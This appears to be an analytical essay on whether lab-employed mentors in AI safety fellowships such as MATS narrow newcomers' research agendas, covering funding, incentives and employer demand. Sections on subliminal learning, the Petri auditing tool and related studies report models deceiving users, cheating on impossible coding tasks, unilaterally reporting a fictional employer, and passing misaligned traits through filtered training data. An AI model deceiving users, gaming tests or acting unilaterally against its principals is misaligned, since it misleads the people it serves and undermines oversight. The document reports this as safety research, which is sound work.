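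In a second reply, a commenter called the letter "just wrong" in several ways, including its low opinion of machine learning engineering as preparation for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend). The commenter also thought that placing people at organisations like Redwood and Anthropic was an explicit part of MATS's mission, and that Leventov therefore shouldn't judge it as an incubator for independent researchers. Leventov answered that MATS had other aims too, but conceded that junior researchers on a lab team with a clear agenda have less need for a strategy of their own. This concession is a bit worrying, because if organisers expect many fellows to join such teams, they have less reason to teach them to question an agenda.

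However, the letter supports the case against lab mentors less than it appears to. Leventov complained that a few months is too short for osmosis to work well. If that's right, fellows don't absorb much of a lab mentor's outlook either. A critic could answer that fellows learn which topics a mentor respects much faster than they learn how to evaluate those topics, so they might adopt the mentor's conclusions without the reasoning. That seems plausible, but Leventov didn't argue it.

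He thought the best number of conceptual approaches to alignment, given the field's resources, was probably five to seven or even fewer, so some convergence of agendas might have suited him.

Teaching strategy directly has also proved difficult. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, wrote in the comments on his post *AI safety undervalues founders* that MATS had often tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but that fellows engaged with them less than with its seminars. One commenter suspected that fellows were too busy competing for extension funding. Kidd doubted that this pressure was still so strong, since most fellows now get an extension. Whatever the reason, fellows who skip the workshops will probably depend more on their mentors for ideas about strategy.

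### Habryka on growth and pressure

Kidd argued in his post that the field gives too little status to people who start organisations, and that this slows its growth. Mentor applications to MATS were growing by 120% a year and fellow applications by 80%, while the number of researchers working in the field was growing by only 25%. At that rate the field would grow about sixfold in eight years, and Kidd was considering how to make it 10 to 100 times larger.

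Habryka replied that growing the field is easy, because companies like Anthropic and Google DeepMind can absorb huge numbers of people, but he thinks the results are bad. In his view, growth mostly moves talent into the labs, and the labs' safety researchers have pressured many others to drastically understate how difficult and dangerous AI is. He also doubted that their work had made much difference, claiming that Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was about as likely as Anthropic's models to stay safe if scaled up to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

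These are serious accusations, and Habryka didn't give much evidence for them in the thread. Nobody can test the claim about Kimi K2 yet, because it concerns systems that don't exist. The claim about pressure is easier to investigate, because someone could compare what researchers said about the risks before and after they joined a lab, and do the same for similar people who stayed outside. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on whether to work at a frontier lab, cites testimony from Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, that institutional pressure distorts what lab employees think and say, and argues that the effect on research directions is even stronger. One insider's account is good evidence that such pressure exists, but not of how many mentors it affects or whether they pass it on.

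Habryka guessed that more and more MATS mentors were looking for people who are good at machine learning, because the organisations hiring for that skill have the most money. Kidd said this was basically correct. Many mentors now care mainly about how well a fellow can carry out research, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. Kidd thinks this is good for the programme, while Habryka thinks it trains people to carry out other people's plans.

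Habryka and Kidd disagreed about how far the trend had gone. Habryka claimed that half the fellows at the end of a recent programme couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence, and Kidd said that was wrong. Someone who had attended both the fourth and the eighth programmes called the claim "sadly somewhat true", but thought most fellows were very concerned. None of them had tested the fellows. If the trend is real, mentors are more likely to influence fellows, because fellows who arrive without their own view of strategy have less basis for questioning the mentor's. But this applies equally to mentors at nonprofits and at labs.

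### Why growth might not correct the bias

A different commenter on Kidd's post explained how a programme could drift towards the labs without anyone intending it. An ordinary start-up learns from its customers whether it is doing well, but an AI safety nonprofit depends on the opinions of funders, labs and the San Francisco Bay Area's AI safety community, where the labs have most of the prestige. Growing a lot also takes a great deal of money. The commenter said that only Open Philanthropy would provide it, and that the funder's dominant outlook was close to Anthropic's. An organiser who responds sensibly to these pressures will tend to support work that the labs want. The commenter added that a sceptic could see MATS itself as a training scheme for companies that can easily afford to train their own staff.

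Kidd liked the comment and agreed that people could concentrate too much on the most prominent agendas, especially where highly paid lab staff and nonprofit funders have close ties. He said MATS guards against this by selecting for variety, applying conflict-of-interest rules, and putting people who disagree on its selection committee. With those practices in place, he expected the problem to shrink as the field grew.

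That depends on how MATS uses its growing power to choose mentors. It accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% for the cohort that began in winter 2026. Its advisers' taste could hardly affect the range of agendas when everyone was accepted, but now it could widen or narrow that range considerably. Ties between labs and funders are also no longer the only way for lab priorities to reach a programme, because Anthropic and OpenAI now run their own fellowships, where MATS's safeguards don't apply.

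### Disagreement about what is neglected

In the same thread, Jeremy complained that MATS had "kicked out" nearly all its mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment and replaced them with people working on easy, useless ones. Kidd explained that this referred to two mentors, and that MATS had consulted its selection committee, which included experts in their field, and considered feedback from past fellows. Kidd said one of them had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a fellow. Jeremy confirmed that he meant these two, said he didn't know the details, and described his comment as low-effort criticism. He also called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered.

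Jeremy didn't withdraw his main objection, which was that most of the field works on the wrong problems and that Kidd can't escape responsibility by deferring to a committee. If he is right, many mentors outside the labs are also steering fellows toward the wrong problems, and replacing lab mentors with typical nonprofit ones would achieve little. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* puts more of the blame on the labs, arguing that most of their safety work enables or excuses further scaling without addressing the hard problems of alignment. A reader who thinks today's methods will probably be good enough has little reason to accept either claim.

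### What would have to be true

For the argument to hold, there has to be an influence effect, and lab mentors have to differ from other mentors in the direction they push fellows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of every 100 fellows with lab mentors go on to work on lab priorities, compared with 48 of every 100 with other mentors. A gap of 22 looks damning. But if 60 of the fellows with lab mentors would have done so without any mentoring, and 40 of the others, then the difference due to the mentor's employer is

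(70 − 60) − (48 − 40) = 2

or two fellows in every hundred. The effect would be much larger if other mentors drew people away from lab priorities. If only 35 of their fellows ended up there, the sum would be 10 − (−5) = 15. None of the critics has produced the figures needed to choose between these cases.

The criticism also depends on labs neglecting worthwhile questions that fellows would otherwise have pursued, since a field can narrow harmlessly by abandoning bad ideas. Akash's main example of a neglected area is governance, while Jeremy is concerned with the harder problems of technical alignment. Moving ten fellowship places from interpretability to governance would therefore address only Akash's concern.

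## The case that lab mentors open good problems to more people

Lab researchers build and test frontier models, so they see early which safety problems arise in real systems. Supporters of lab mentoring think newcomers lack this knowledge because much of it is unwritten and people pick it up by working together. They also argue that whoever builds the most capable AI will need a strong safety team, and that fellowships give people a way into the field without a PhD, publications or contacts.

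Akash's doubts about lab careers prompted replies along these lines from Nanda and Kidd, in the 2024 discussion of MATS's retrospective.

### Nanda and Kidd on lab safety teams

Nanda began by saying that "as a Google DeepMind employee I'm obviously pretty biased". He thought it reasonable for most fellows in that cohort to want lab jobs, provided they joined safety teams. He agreed that joining teams that make models more capable would be bad. In interpretability, he thought Anthropic had a fantastic team and Google DeepMind and OpenAI had decent ones. The main alternatives were the London alignment organisation Apollo Research and a few university groups. He was less sure about control, where he admired Redwood's work but believed Redwood wasn't hiring. For evaluations, which test what models can do or tend to do, he saw good arguments for both labs and outside bodies.

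He also had more general reasons. He thought it was extremely important that whoever builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) has a world-class alignment team. Some research requires direct access to frontier models. Most fellows are early in their careers, and he expected them to learn more at a lab, especially about engineering. His argument assumes that fellows want to stay in the field they worked on at MATS, which in his experience is often but not always true.

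Most of this is an argument for working at a lab, and only part of it applies to having a mentor there. A lab's employees can study its internal models, but fellows usually can't. Anthropic told applicants for a 2026 cohort that they would mainly use outside infrastructure, such as open-source models and public interfaces. A mentor can still get a fellow better resources. Dan Valentine, who now works at Anthropic, says in a testimonial for MATS that his mentor got the team access to more models and a large compute budget, and introduced them to future collaborators.

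Kidd's reasons were about staffing lab safety teams. He wanted these teams to be larger, and thought MATS probably led to more hires by improving the applicant pool. He also wanted their members to have more research experience and a stronger commitment to reducing risk, and believed MATS helped with both. Lab mentors can watch a fellow work for up to six and a half months before deciding whether to hire them, which should reveal far more than an interview.

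One worry is that MATS trains people who then make AI more capable. Kidd said that only 3.7% of surveyed alumni reported working on capabilities, though alumni of a safety programme have some reason to describe their work as safety. He would still prefer people on capabilities teams to care about risk, but accepted that MATS also makes them better researchers, which counts against that benefit. He took seriously the possibility that well-meaning people might change their values after joining a lab, and MATS was planning a workshop on lab safety culture for that summer.

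Kidd's argument about team size depends on whether a shortage of good applicants limits hiring. If a lab has ten openings and fifty good applicants, one more good applicant can change who gets hired but not how many. Kidd thought at the time that the labs were unlikely to keep hiring indefinitely. This objection doesn't apply to his argument about quality, because a better-prepared person in one of the ten jobs might do more useful work even if the team stays the same size.

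### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic based its fellowship on about a dozen projects it had completed with outside collaborators in the previous year, which it credited with speeding up its own safety work. Many of these projects appeared at leading conferences. One studied whether debates between language models help people reach more truthful answers. Anthropic also thought the field needed a broader pool of researchers, and that many engineers wanted to move into safety but didn't know how. It designed the programme mainly for people in the middle of a technical career.

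Anthropic also wanted a diversity of perspectives, and it reports that successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity, among other subjects. Their diversity is mainly in background. A physicist and a security engineer might bring different methods to a question that an Anthropic researcher has already chosen. The questions will vary only as much as the mentors' ideas do, unless fellows can bring their own. The areas on offer do range widely, from AI security to model welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have interests that matter morally.

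The claim about admitting outsiders is also partly right. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025), Johnny Lin, who leads Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, says that many past MATS fellows had no previous research experience, while encouraging readers to apply to Nanda's stream. But MATS's figures on referees suggest that contacts still help, even though applicants don't formally need them.

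### Circuit tracing

Anthropic's circuit-tracing project is a good test of the claim about unwritten knowledge, because the mentors had helped invent the method. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built a public version of it with mentoring from Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Decode Research then added this version to its website, Neuronpedia.

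The tools show some of the steps a model takes towards its next word. They rely on transcoders, which are extra networks trained to imitate parts of the model using features that people can often interpret. One feature might respond to Texas and another to capital cities. The software runs the model on a prompt, holds certain parts of the computation fixed, and calculates how much each feature contributes directly to the later ones:

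effect of feature A on feature B = activity of A × strength of the link from A to B

If A has an activity of 3 and the link has a strength of 0.5, A adds 1.5 to the input of B. The software repeats this for the other features, removes weak links and draws the remaining ones as an attribution graph. A researcher can then change a feature's activity to test whether the graph is right.

Lin's example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph suggested that the model gets from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to its capital. When Lin's team suppressed the features for "capital", the output changed to "Texas". When they suppressed "Texas" instead, it changed to "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature produced "Sacramento". Lin calls this strong evidence for the explanation but not proof.

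Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues report in *circuit-tracer* (2025) that Anthropic's algorithm had no public implementation when they made theirs. Their version works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source work on such circuits had stopped at 2 billion. People without programming skills or their own hardware can use it through a browser. But the graphs it produces often fail to show why the model attends to some words rather than others, and when the transcoders imitate the model poorly, much of the graph may come from errors that nobody can interpret.

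Other researchers took it up quickly. By August 2025, Google DeepMind, the interpretability company Goodfire, the open research group EleutherAI and Decode had joined Anthropic in publishing a study of the method, for which four teams together trained and compared eleven kinds of transcoder. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes the fellows' library as the open-source reference implementation and proposes a way to reduce the manual work of labelling its graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the fellows' adaptation to extend the method to models that process images. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training transcoders and making attribution graphs, cites the fellows' library and had funding from the German government and several philanthropic funders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also uses the fellows' tools,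 but it appears to be by Hanna and Ameisen, so it is better evidence of a lasting collaboration than of outside use.

Anthropic also had some unwritten knowledge to pass on. Lin says it spent significant time helping other organisations, including his own, understand the method and implement it properly. They would have needed less help if the papers had been enough. Lin was a partner in the project, so he may have been generous to Anthropic, but he also saw how much help his own team needed.

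The project is much weaker evidence that fellowships open problems to newcomers. Hanna was at the University of Amsterdam and had already released a tool for finding circuits in 2024. EleutherAI produced an open implementation of Anthropic's algorithm at about the same time as the fellows, so outsiders would probably have got a public version anyway, though perhaps a less convenient one. The fellowship gave Hanna direct access to the people who knew the method best, and probably saved everyone else some time.

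### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. In the fellows' experiment, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls produced sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference. Anthropic says the effect can also transmit misaligned behaviour, and that careful filtering of the data doesn't prevent it. This matters because companies often train models on text from other models, and might find nothing wrong when they inspect it.

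Researchers outside Anthropic have since tested the finding and disputed parts of it. Nief, Fu and colleagues at the University of Chicago argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect depends on LoRA, a popular training shortcut that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The addition's capacity depends on a number called its rank. A preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Very low or high ranks weakened the effect, and it disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model.

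The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation. In one of the Chicago experiments, a student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers about its favourite animal when it had the same system prompt as in training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, compared with 8.9% before any training.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer in a much smaller model even when they trained all its weights. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, contrary to Anthropic's claim that it only occurs when teacher and student share the same base model, though the effect was usually much weaker between different models. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of trained students preferred the target animal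 more than every student in the comparison group did. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% did, and the typical increase among those was under one percentage point.

At Stanford, Hu, Koyejo and Potts took the work in a more practical direction with *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). They searched for a prompt that would make the original model likely to produce the suspicious data, then read the prompt. In the standard number experiment, they identified the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 attempts. The method sometimes worked on data that hadn't changed the student, which suggests the trait can be in the data even when ordinary training doesn't pick it up.

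People at other institutions found the fellows' work worth checking, correcting and building on, which is a good sign. A lab may have helped people notice the problem, but the follow-up studies show that researchers could study it without a lab mentor once someone had described it. The small-model study had two lead authors, one independent and one at the University of Cincinnati, who worked through EleutherAI's summer programme.

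### Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) credits both MATS and the company's own fellowship, so it can be counted as a fellowship project. Petri is a tool for finding out how a model behaves in situations its developers haven't tested by hand. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences, and an "auditor" model acts it out with the model under test, inventing documents and tools as needed. If an approach fails, the auditor can go back and try another. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception.

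In a pilot, the developers tested 14 models on 111 scenarios. Five models took turns as auditor, producing 555 transcripts per tested model, and the same five judged every transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied as the safest overall, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. Some models tried to report their fictional employer for wrongdoing even when the company was only putting clean water into the ocean. Anthropic warned that the pilot wasn't a definitive benchmark, and found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own company.

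Petri grew out of auditing agents that Anthropic had already used on its own models, which fits the claim that labs learn from real systems. Early auditing agents asked leading questions, gave up after a refusal or invented tools with implausibly vague names. Anthropic published these lessons with the tool, so a newcomer can learn them without a mentor. Evidently, some of the labs' knowledge is unwritten only because nobody has taken the time to record it.

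The UK government's AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says the institute later made Petri a major part of its testing for whether models would sabotage AI research. Two studies from September 2026 also used it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) ran 1,500 audits for each of several ways of editing training data, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used 101 of Petri's ready-made scenarios to study misalignment in models that had learned to cheat.

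In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues call Petri a leading tool but find that its scores depend heavily on how researchers set it up. They measured how often models cheated on impossible coding tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. Giving the auditor real software to draw on cut one average score from 4.8 to 1.3. Giving it records of a model's earlier tests, with a summary of what those tests measured, raised another from 1.7 to 6.1. The summary alone produced most of this kind of increase. Researchers who use Petri therefore have to pilot their setup carefully before trusting its scores.

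Outside use of Petri can also spread a lab's way of working to people who never had a lab mentor. *Shallow Beliefs* measures misalignment using eight of the categories that came with Petri. Anthropic encourages users to write their own categories, but using existing ones is easier. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the tool stays independent of any AI company.

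### Did a lab mentor help create Apollo?

Marius Hobbhahn attended MATS in winter 2022–23 with Evan Hubinger as his mentor, and later founded Apollo Research. In his testimonial for MATS, he says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". If Hubinger worked at a lab at the time, a lab mentor seems to have helped start an independent organisation.

MATS lists Anthropic as Hubinger's employer in its entry on Hobbhahn. But its entry on a fellow from summer 2022 describes Hubinger as "then a Research Fellow at MIRI", the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. MATS doesn't say when he moved. He may have joined Anthropic before or during Hobbhahn's fellowship, or MATS may have listed his later employer. Apollo is therefore a doubtful example of lab mentoring.

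Hobbhahn says that founders need to know and trust one another, and that MATS let people with similar agendas see each other's work before committing to anything. A nonprofit mentor in the same building could have made that possible, so his explanation doesn't depend on where Hubinger worked. Hobbhahn was also not a typical newcomer, since he had done a PhD in machine learning and worked independently on alignment research before he arrived.

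Another of Hubinger's fellows, Jesse Hoogland, is a better example of someone developing a separate agenda. He joined a stream on deceptive AI, became interested in how models develop during training, and now runs Timaeus, which studies this. He calls MATS the turning point in his career. The date of Hubinger's move matters here too, but Hubinger's topic didn't prevent Hoogland from finding a different one.

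Joseph Bloom has a clearer link to a lab mentor. Nanda mentored him at MATS, and he now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. His career shows that a lab mentor's fellow can work outside the mentor's lab, but he joined an existing institution, so it doesn't show that lab mentoring creates new organisations. MATS chose these people for its website because their careers went well, so their stories can't show how common such careers are among fellows.

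### Access and choice

The main objection to the case for lab mentoring is that fellows can gain access to a problem without having a free choice among problems. Anthropic's fellows mostly work on their mentors' ideas, so someone who wants to study a question outside the company's priorities may have to go elsewhere. A place on a circuit-tracing project is a good opportunity for someone who wants to trace circuits. It is still an opportunity for someone whose only alternative was no funded research, but their accepting it is weak evidence of what they would have chosen.

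Supporters can reasonably answer that beginners seldom have a free choice of research topic. Without a fellowship, many would have no supervisor, little compute and perhaps no good research question. A few months on a mentor's problem might leave them better able to pursue their own. University students also often start by working on a supervisor's topic.

That answer is strongest when lab fellowships add to the places available. It is weaker if they draw money, mentors or strong applicants away from other programmes, because some people would then gain access to the labs' problems while others lost access to different ones. It also depends on what fellows learn. Fellows who learn to design convincing experiments can use that skill on many questions, which gives them more freedom to choose their research than fellows who mainly learn one company's tools, even if the latter do excellent work.

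Published papers and successful alumni don't show whether fellows gained options, because they don't show what the same people could have done otherwise. Thomas Larsen's MATS testimonial is somewhat better evidence, because he says he would otherwise have been studying infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical approach to reasoning under uncertainty, alone and without his own view of which parts of alignment mattered. He estimates that MATS helped him learn more than three times as fast. This is one person's guess about what would have happened without the program, and his mentors, John Wentworth and Nate Soares, worked outside the labs.

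Researchers could get better evidence by asking applicants, before they get a decision, which projects they have the skills, supervision, money and computing power to start within three months. A year after the programme, they could ask the same question of the fellows and of people who narrowly missed a place. If the fellows' lists had grown more, the fellowship probably gave them new options. Independent judges would need to group similar projects so that five ways to improve the same monitor aren't counted as five agendas.

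The comparison would also have to separate lab-employed mentors from others, since any good mentor might expand a newcomer's options. Programmes could help by recording which projects fellows proposed and which of those got a mentor. The case for lab mentoring would be much stronger if fellows with lab mentors could start more kinds of project afterwards, including some their mentors would never have suggested. Fellows who could only start more projects like their mentor's would have gained access to research but not much choice about what to work on.

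## The case that the mentor's employer is not the main cause

Fellows' research might narrow in much the same way even if no mentor worked at a lab. Fellows have a few months and need something to show at the end. Funders and employers mostly want good experimenters, and a programme can only offer subjects it finds mentors for. Nobody seems to have made this whole argument, but people on both sides of the dispute about labs have made parts of it.

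### Short programmes and legible output

In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a MATS mentor wrote that a large majority of the projects at a recent cohort's poster session looked "shallow" to him, and that few seemed even to be heading towards deep scientific work. He acknowledged that he had only skimmed them and that deep work is hard to finish in three months. The mentor is probably Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works independently, since the comment closely matches how he runs his own stream.

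He attributed this more to fellows' career incentives than to mentors. Even if a mentor wants fellows to spend their time thinking, a legible project will help their career prospects more. He contrasted this with his own 2017 internship under the safety researcher Owain Evans, when he spent three months mostly thinking about AI safety and wrote some blog posts but nothing particularly legible. He believes it nudged him towards thinking more deeply later, though he finds it hard to say how much.

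Some invented numbers show why a deadline favours small experiments. Suppose an experiment takes three weeks and has an even chance of giving a publishable result, and writing up takes another three weeks. A fellow with twelve weeks can try three experiments, so the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

or about 88%. With ten weeks there is time for only two experiments, and the chance falls to 75%. A conceptual question that takes all nine research weeks, with the same even chance of success, leaves the fellow with nothing half the time. Many conceptual questions take far longer than nine weeks.

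The current MATS cohort runs from 28 September to 4 December 2026, just under ten weeks, and MATS has scheduled just under twelve weeks for winter 2027. If short deadlines cause research agendas to converge, convergence should be somewhat worse at MATS than in the labs' own fellowships, which last longer but also push fellows towards papers.

Programmes, too, need output that outsiders can easily assess. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 cohort, it listed more than 150 papers, over 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37, meaning that 37 of the papers had at least 37 citations each. A fellow who spends the summer clarifying a difficult concept adds nothing to these numbers.

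The funded extension should relieve some of the pressure, since most fellows get one. Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that apart from the mentor's feedback, the biggest factor in who gets an extension is a research plan fellows write midway. The plan has to explain which danger the research addresses and how it would help. A fellow can do that without any results, so MATS doesn't strictly require a quick paper. MATS is also more patient with fellows in its theory track. It wants something concrete by the end, but accepts conceptual write-ups and expects many fellows to keep refining their results afterwards.

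A mentor can also resist the pressure. The commenter had chosen people for his latest cohort who would be happy to think throughout without feeling they had to produce anything legible. "We'll see how that goes," he wrote. Ngo writes on his MATS page, *Richard Ngo*, that he gives fellows a lot of freedom and asks only that they aim for a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting. One recent project treated a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game with partly conflicting interests. So fellows can do conceptual work in twelve weeks if the mentor picks people who can leave without a paper, but this means the work goes to people with savings, another job to return to or unusual confidence.

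### From theory to experiments

Habryka thought the typical MATS fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts. Kidd replied that technical ability had risen steadily, judging by mentors' ratings, placements and a standard coding test. He thought Habryka was instead noticing a shift from theoretical mentors and agendas to empirical ones. Kidd would bet that fellows now spend much more time on experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than they did three years earlier.

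Another commenter suggested that the first cohorts attracted people who had been interested in AI safety for years. Once most of those people had applied, later and larger cohorts had to draw on people newer to the field. The former fellow who attended both the fourth and eighth programmes thought quality had slipped slightly, but also remembered that the fourth had more very incompetent people. If either explanation is right, fellows would know less about strategy even if every mentor worked at a nonprofit.

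Kidd's explanation is incomplete because it leaves out why the mentors became more empirical. They may have done so because better models gave researchers more to experiment on. But if they did so because labs were paying for experimental skill, the labs would still be an underlying cause of the convergence.

It's also unclear how much theory has lost. Kidd thinks the proportion of fellows with a strong conceptual bent has fallen while their number has generally grown, because MATS selects mentors partly for variety. If conceptual fellows went from 10 of 30 to 20 of 120, for example, their share would halve while their number doubled. The falling share matters to someone worried about theory losing influence, but the number matters more for whether an agenda survives, since a few dozen people can keep several unfashionable agendas going.

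### Who pays for MATS

No lab appears in the lists of funders that MATS thanked in 2024 and early 2026. In 2024 it thanked Open Philanthropy, DALHAP Investments, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grantors, and donors on the funding platform Manifund. By early 2026 it was thanking Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Longview Philanthropy.

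Kidd told Haimes that Open Philanthropy, the largest of these funders, influenced the choice of mentors. From early on, he tried to work out how it made funding decisions so that MATS could do the same thing better. He filled the mentor selection committee with experts whom Open Philanthropy consulted or would consult. Open Philanthropy liked the system and gave MATS more money over time.

Haimes said this sounded like a red flag, or at least an orange one, since MATS seemed to be choosing mentors according to what would get it funded. Kidd disagreed. He accepted that MATS had discussed research topics with the funder more in the early days, but said it had not consulted the funder on mentors for at least two and a half years. He compared MATS to a regranter, an organisation that a funder trusts to pass its money on. Kidd's reply answers the worry about direct interference, but the funder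 has little need to interfere if MATS's advisers already share its judgement.

Funders also seem to prefer established agendas. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, May 2024) reports that funders of independent researchers would rather see proposals on relatively few promising directions than on many speculative new ones. The examples it gives of established directions include the agendas of MATS mentors. This is circular, because funders' experts help decide who mentors at MATS, and being a MATS mentor then helps make an agenda look established to funders. These agendas could become dominant without any lab taking part.

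Other funders could break the circle. Kidd said that some, such as Longview, are more selective about which research they want MATS to support, because they look for gaps that Coefficient Giving has left. But he claimed that such gaps are very hard to find. Either Coefficient Giving funds nearly everything worthwhile, or the other funders have similar ideas about what is worthwhile. Few grantmakers are available to disagree, since *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring and training, puts their number at a few dozen worldwide.

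MATS still has some discretion over which mentors it accepts. Kidd said that 275 prospective mentors applied for summer 2026 and MATS rejected about 80% of them. It automatically accepted the 10% its 30 advisers rated highest and rejected roughly the bottom 40%, so about 28 of the roughly 55 successful applicants got in on ratings alone. MATS picked the rest itself, using past fellows' feedback on returning mentors and a list of agendas it thought deserved a boost. If the mentors in that half also converge on a few agendas, MATS will have a harder time blaming its advisers or funders.

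### What employers ask for

MATS based the 2024 report on 31 anonymous interviews with researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. The report divides people into three rough types. Iterators are strong experimenters who learn quickly from each result and go straight on to the next test. Connectors link experiments to theory and come up with new directions. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to take part, but are most valuable as managers and communicators. As yams and colleagues summarise it, demand looked like this:

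| Kind of organisation | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Lab safety teams | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Labs wanted Iterators because they had a large backlog of experiments. Small organisations wanted them because most of these organisations exist to pursue one founder's idea, so they need people to work on it and have little use for someone with a rival one. One interviewee complained about the number of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Academics also wanted Iterators most, though they valued Connectors more than the labs and small organisations did.

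This is fairly good evidence that demand for experimenters goes well beyond the labs, but much weaker evidence about what the field needs. One reader pointed out that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they want is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The report also left out theoretical work without a strong basis in experiments because there were few jobs or grants for it. That is reasonable in a guide to the job market, but anyone who uses the guide to decide whom to train will help keep those jobs scarce.

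MATS decided to favour Iterators in selection because they were relatively easy to identify, train and place. It also concluded that judging Connectors by short-term output would harm their development, and that MATS should be more like a residency than a bootcamp for them. Kidd later told Haimes that the people he most associates with new ideas say they already have too many and need help carrying them out. Haimes passed on a friend's worry that the field was training paralegals instead of lawyers. Kidd thought this understated what Iterators do, since they form and test their own hypotheses within an existing approach, much as he did as a physics PhD student.

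When MATS carried out another 23 interviews in late 2025, employers still strongly preferred Iterators. But most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. If fellowships then return to conceptual work with the same mentors, that would support the view that demand matters more than the mentor's employer.

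The interviews also suggest that short programmes suit employers badly. Some interviewees said three-month projects are often too short to show whether a fellow can work independently or only does well under close supervision. Yet some organisations wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. Those trials would produce less research and leave fellows even less time for their own questions.

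### The shortage of governance mentors

MATS had trouble finding governance mentors even when it tried. Ahead of the 2024–25 programmes, it approached 25 researchers and asked them to spread the word. Seven researchers expressed interest, and they may not all have been among the original 25. MATS said at the time that it was short of mentors in this area, not money. Besides competition from other fellowships, it suspected that some governance researchers didn't want to be associated with technical alignment or with Berkeley's rationalist community.

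*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy, and guesses that several hundred people finish them each year. Newcomers to governance can therefore train outside MATS, so its technical cohort may partly reflect a division of labour between programmes. The review cautions that its findings on governance are the least certain, because there is little recent public information on what employers there need.

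A shortage of mentors can also sustain itself, because an area with few senior people can train few juniors and so has few senior people later. Interpretability has an advantage because its former fellows can return as mentors. Neither process depends on who employs the mentors, although a lab that hires many interpretability researchers will speed up the growth in interpretability mentors.

### How labs shape these causes

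Critics of the labs can accept nearly all of this and still blame the labs. Fellows want legible papers because they want jobs, and many of the best-paid and most prestigious jobs are at labs. Habryka's complaint that MATS trains people to carry out other people's plans fits this, since large and growing organisations need many such people. MATS guessed in 2024 that policy jobs tend to have worse pay and working conditions than similarly useful jobs at labs. A nonprofit can therefore lose a potential governance mentor to a lab years before anyone would invite them to mentor.

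However, labs don't explain all of the convergence. Even if no lab existed, a four-person nonprofit would still want people to work on its founder's idea, and conceptual work would still be difficult to finish in ten weeks. Labs could also be a major cause of convergence even if lab-employed mentors are a minor one. If lab employees stopped mentoring but labs kept hiring, fellows would still have most of the same reasons to run small, publishable experiments. Those reasons would probably weaken a lot if labs stopped hiring safety researchers, even if their employees kept mentoring.

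The number of fellows also suggests that the mentor's employer is not the main cause, since salaries and job openings can influence every fellow, including those who never meet a lab employee. The rough estimate that 40% of fellows had a lab-employed mentor covers only MATS, Anthropic and ERA. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, and three MATS cohorts of 120 would be about a sixth of them. Some of the other programmes must also have mentors from labs, but nobody seems to have counted how many.

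### A prediction about mentors outside the labs

If the mentor's employer isn't the main cause, fellows with mentors outside the labs should show the same narrowing over time as fellows in the same programme with lab-employed mentors. One way to measure narrowing is the effective number of agendas, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of fellows working on each. Four equally popular agendas give 1 ÷ (4 × 0.25²) = 4. If one grows to 70% of fellows and the others shrink to 10% each, the effective number falls to 1 ÷ (0.49 + 0.03), or about 1.9, even though all four still exist.

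The two groups don't need to start at the same level. If the figure fell from 4 to 2 in lab-employed mentors' streams and from 8 to 4 in the others, a shared cause would be the natural explanation. If it fell only in the lab-employed mentors' streams, the mentor's employer would look much more important.

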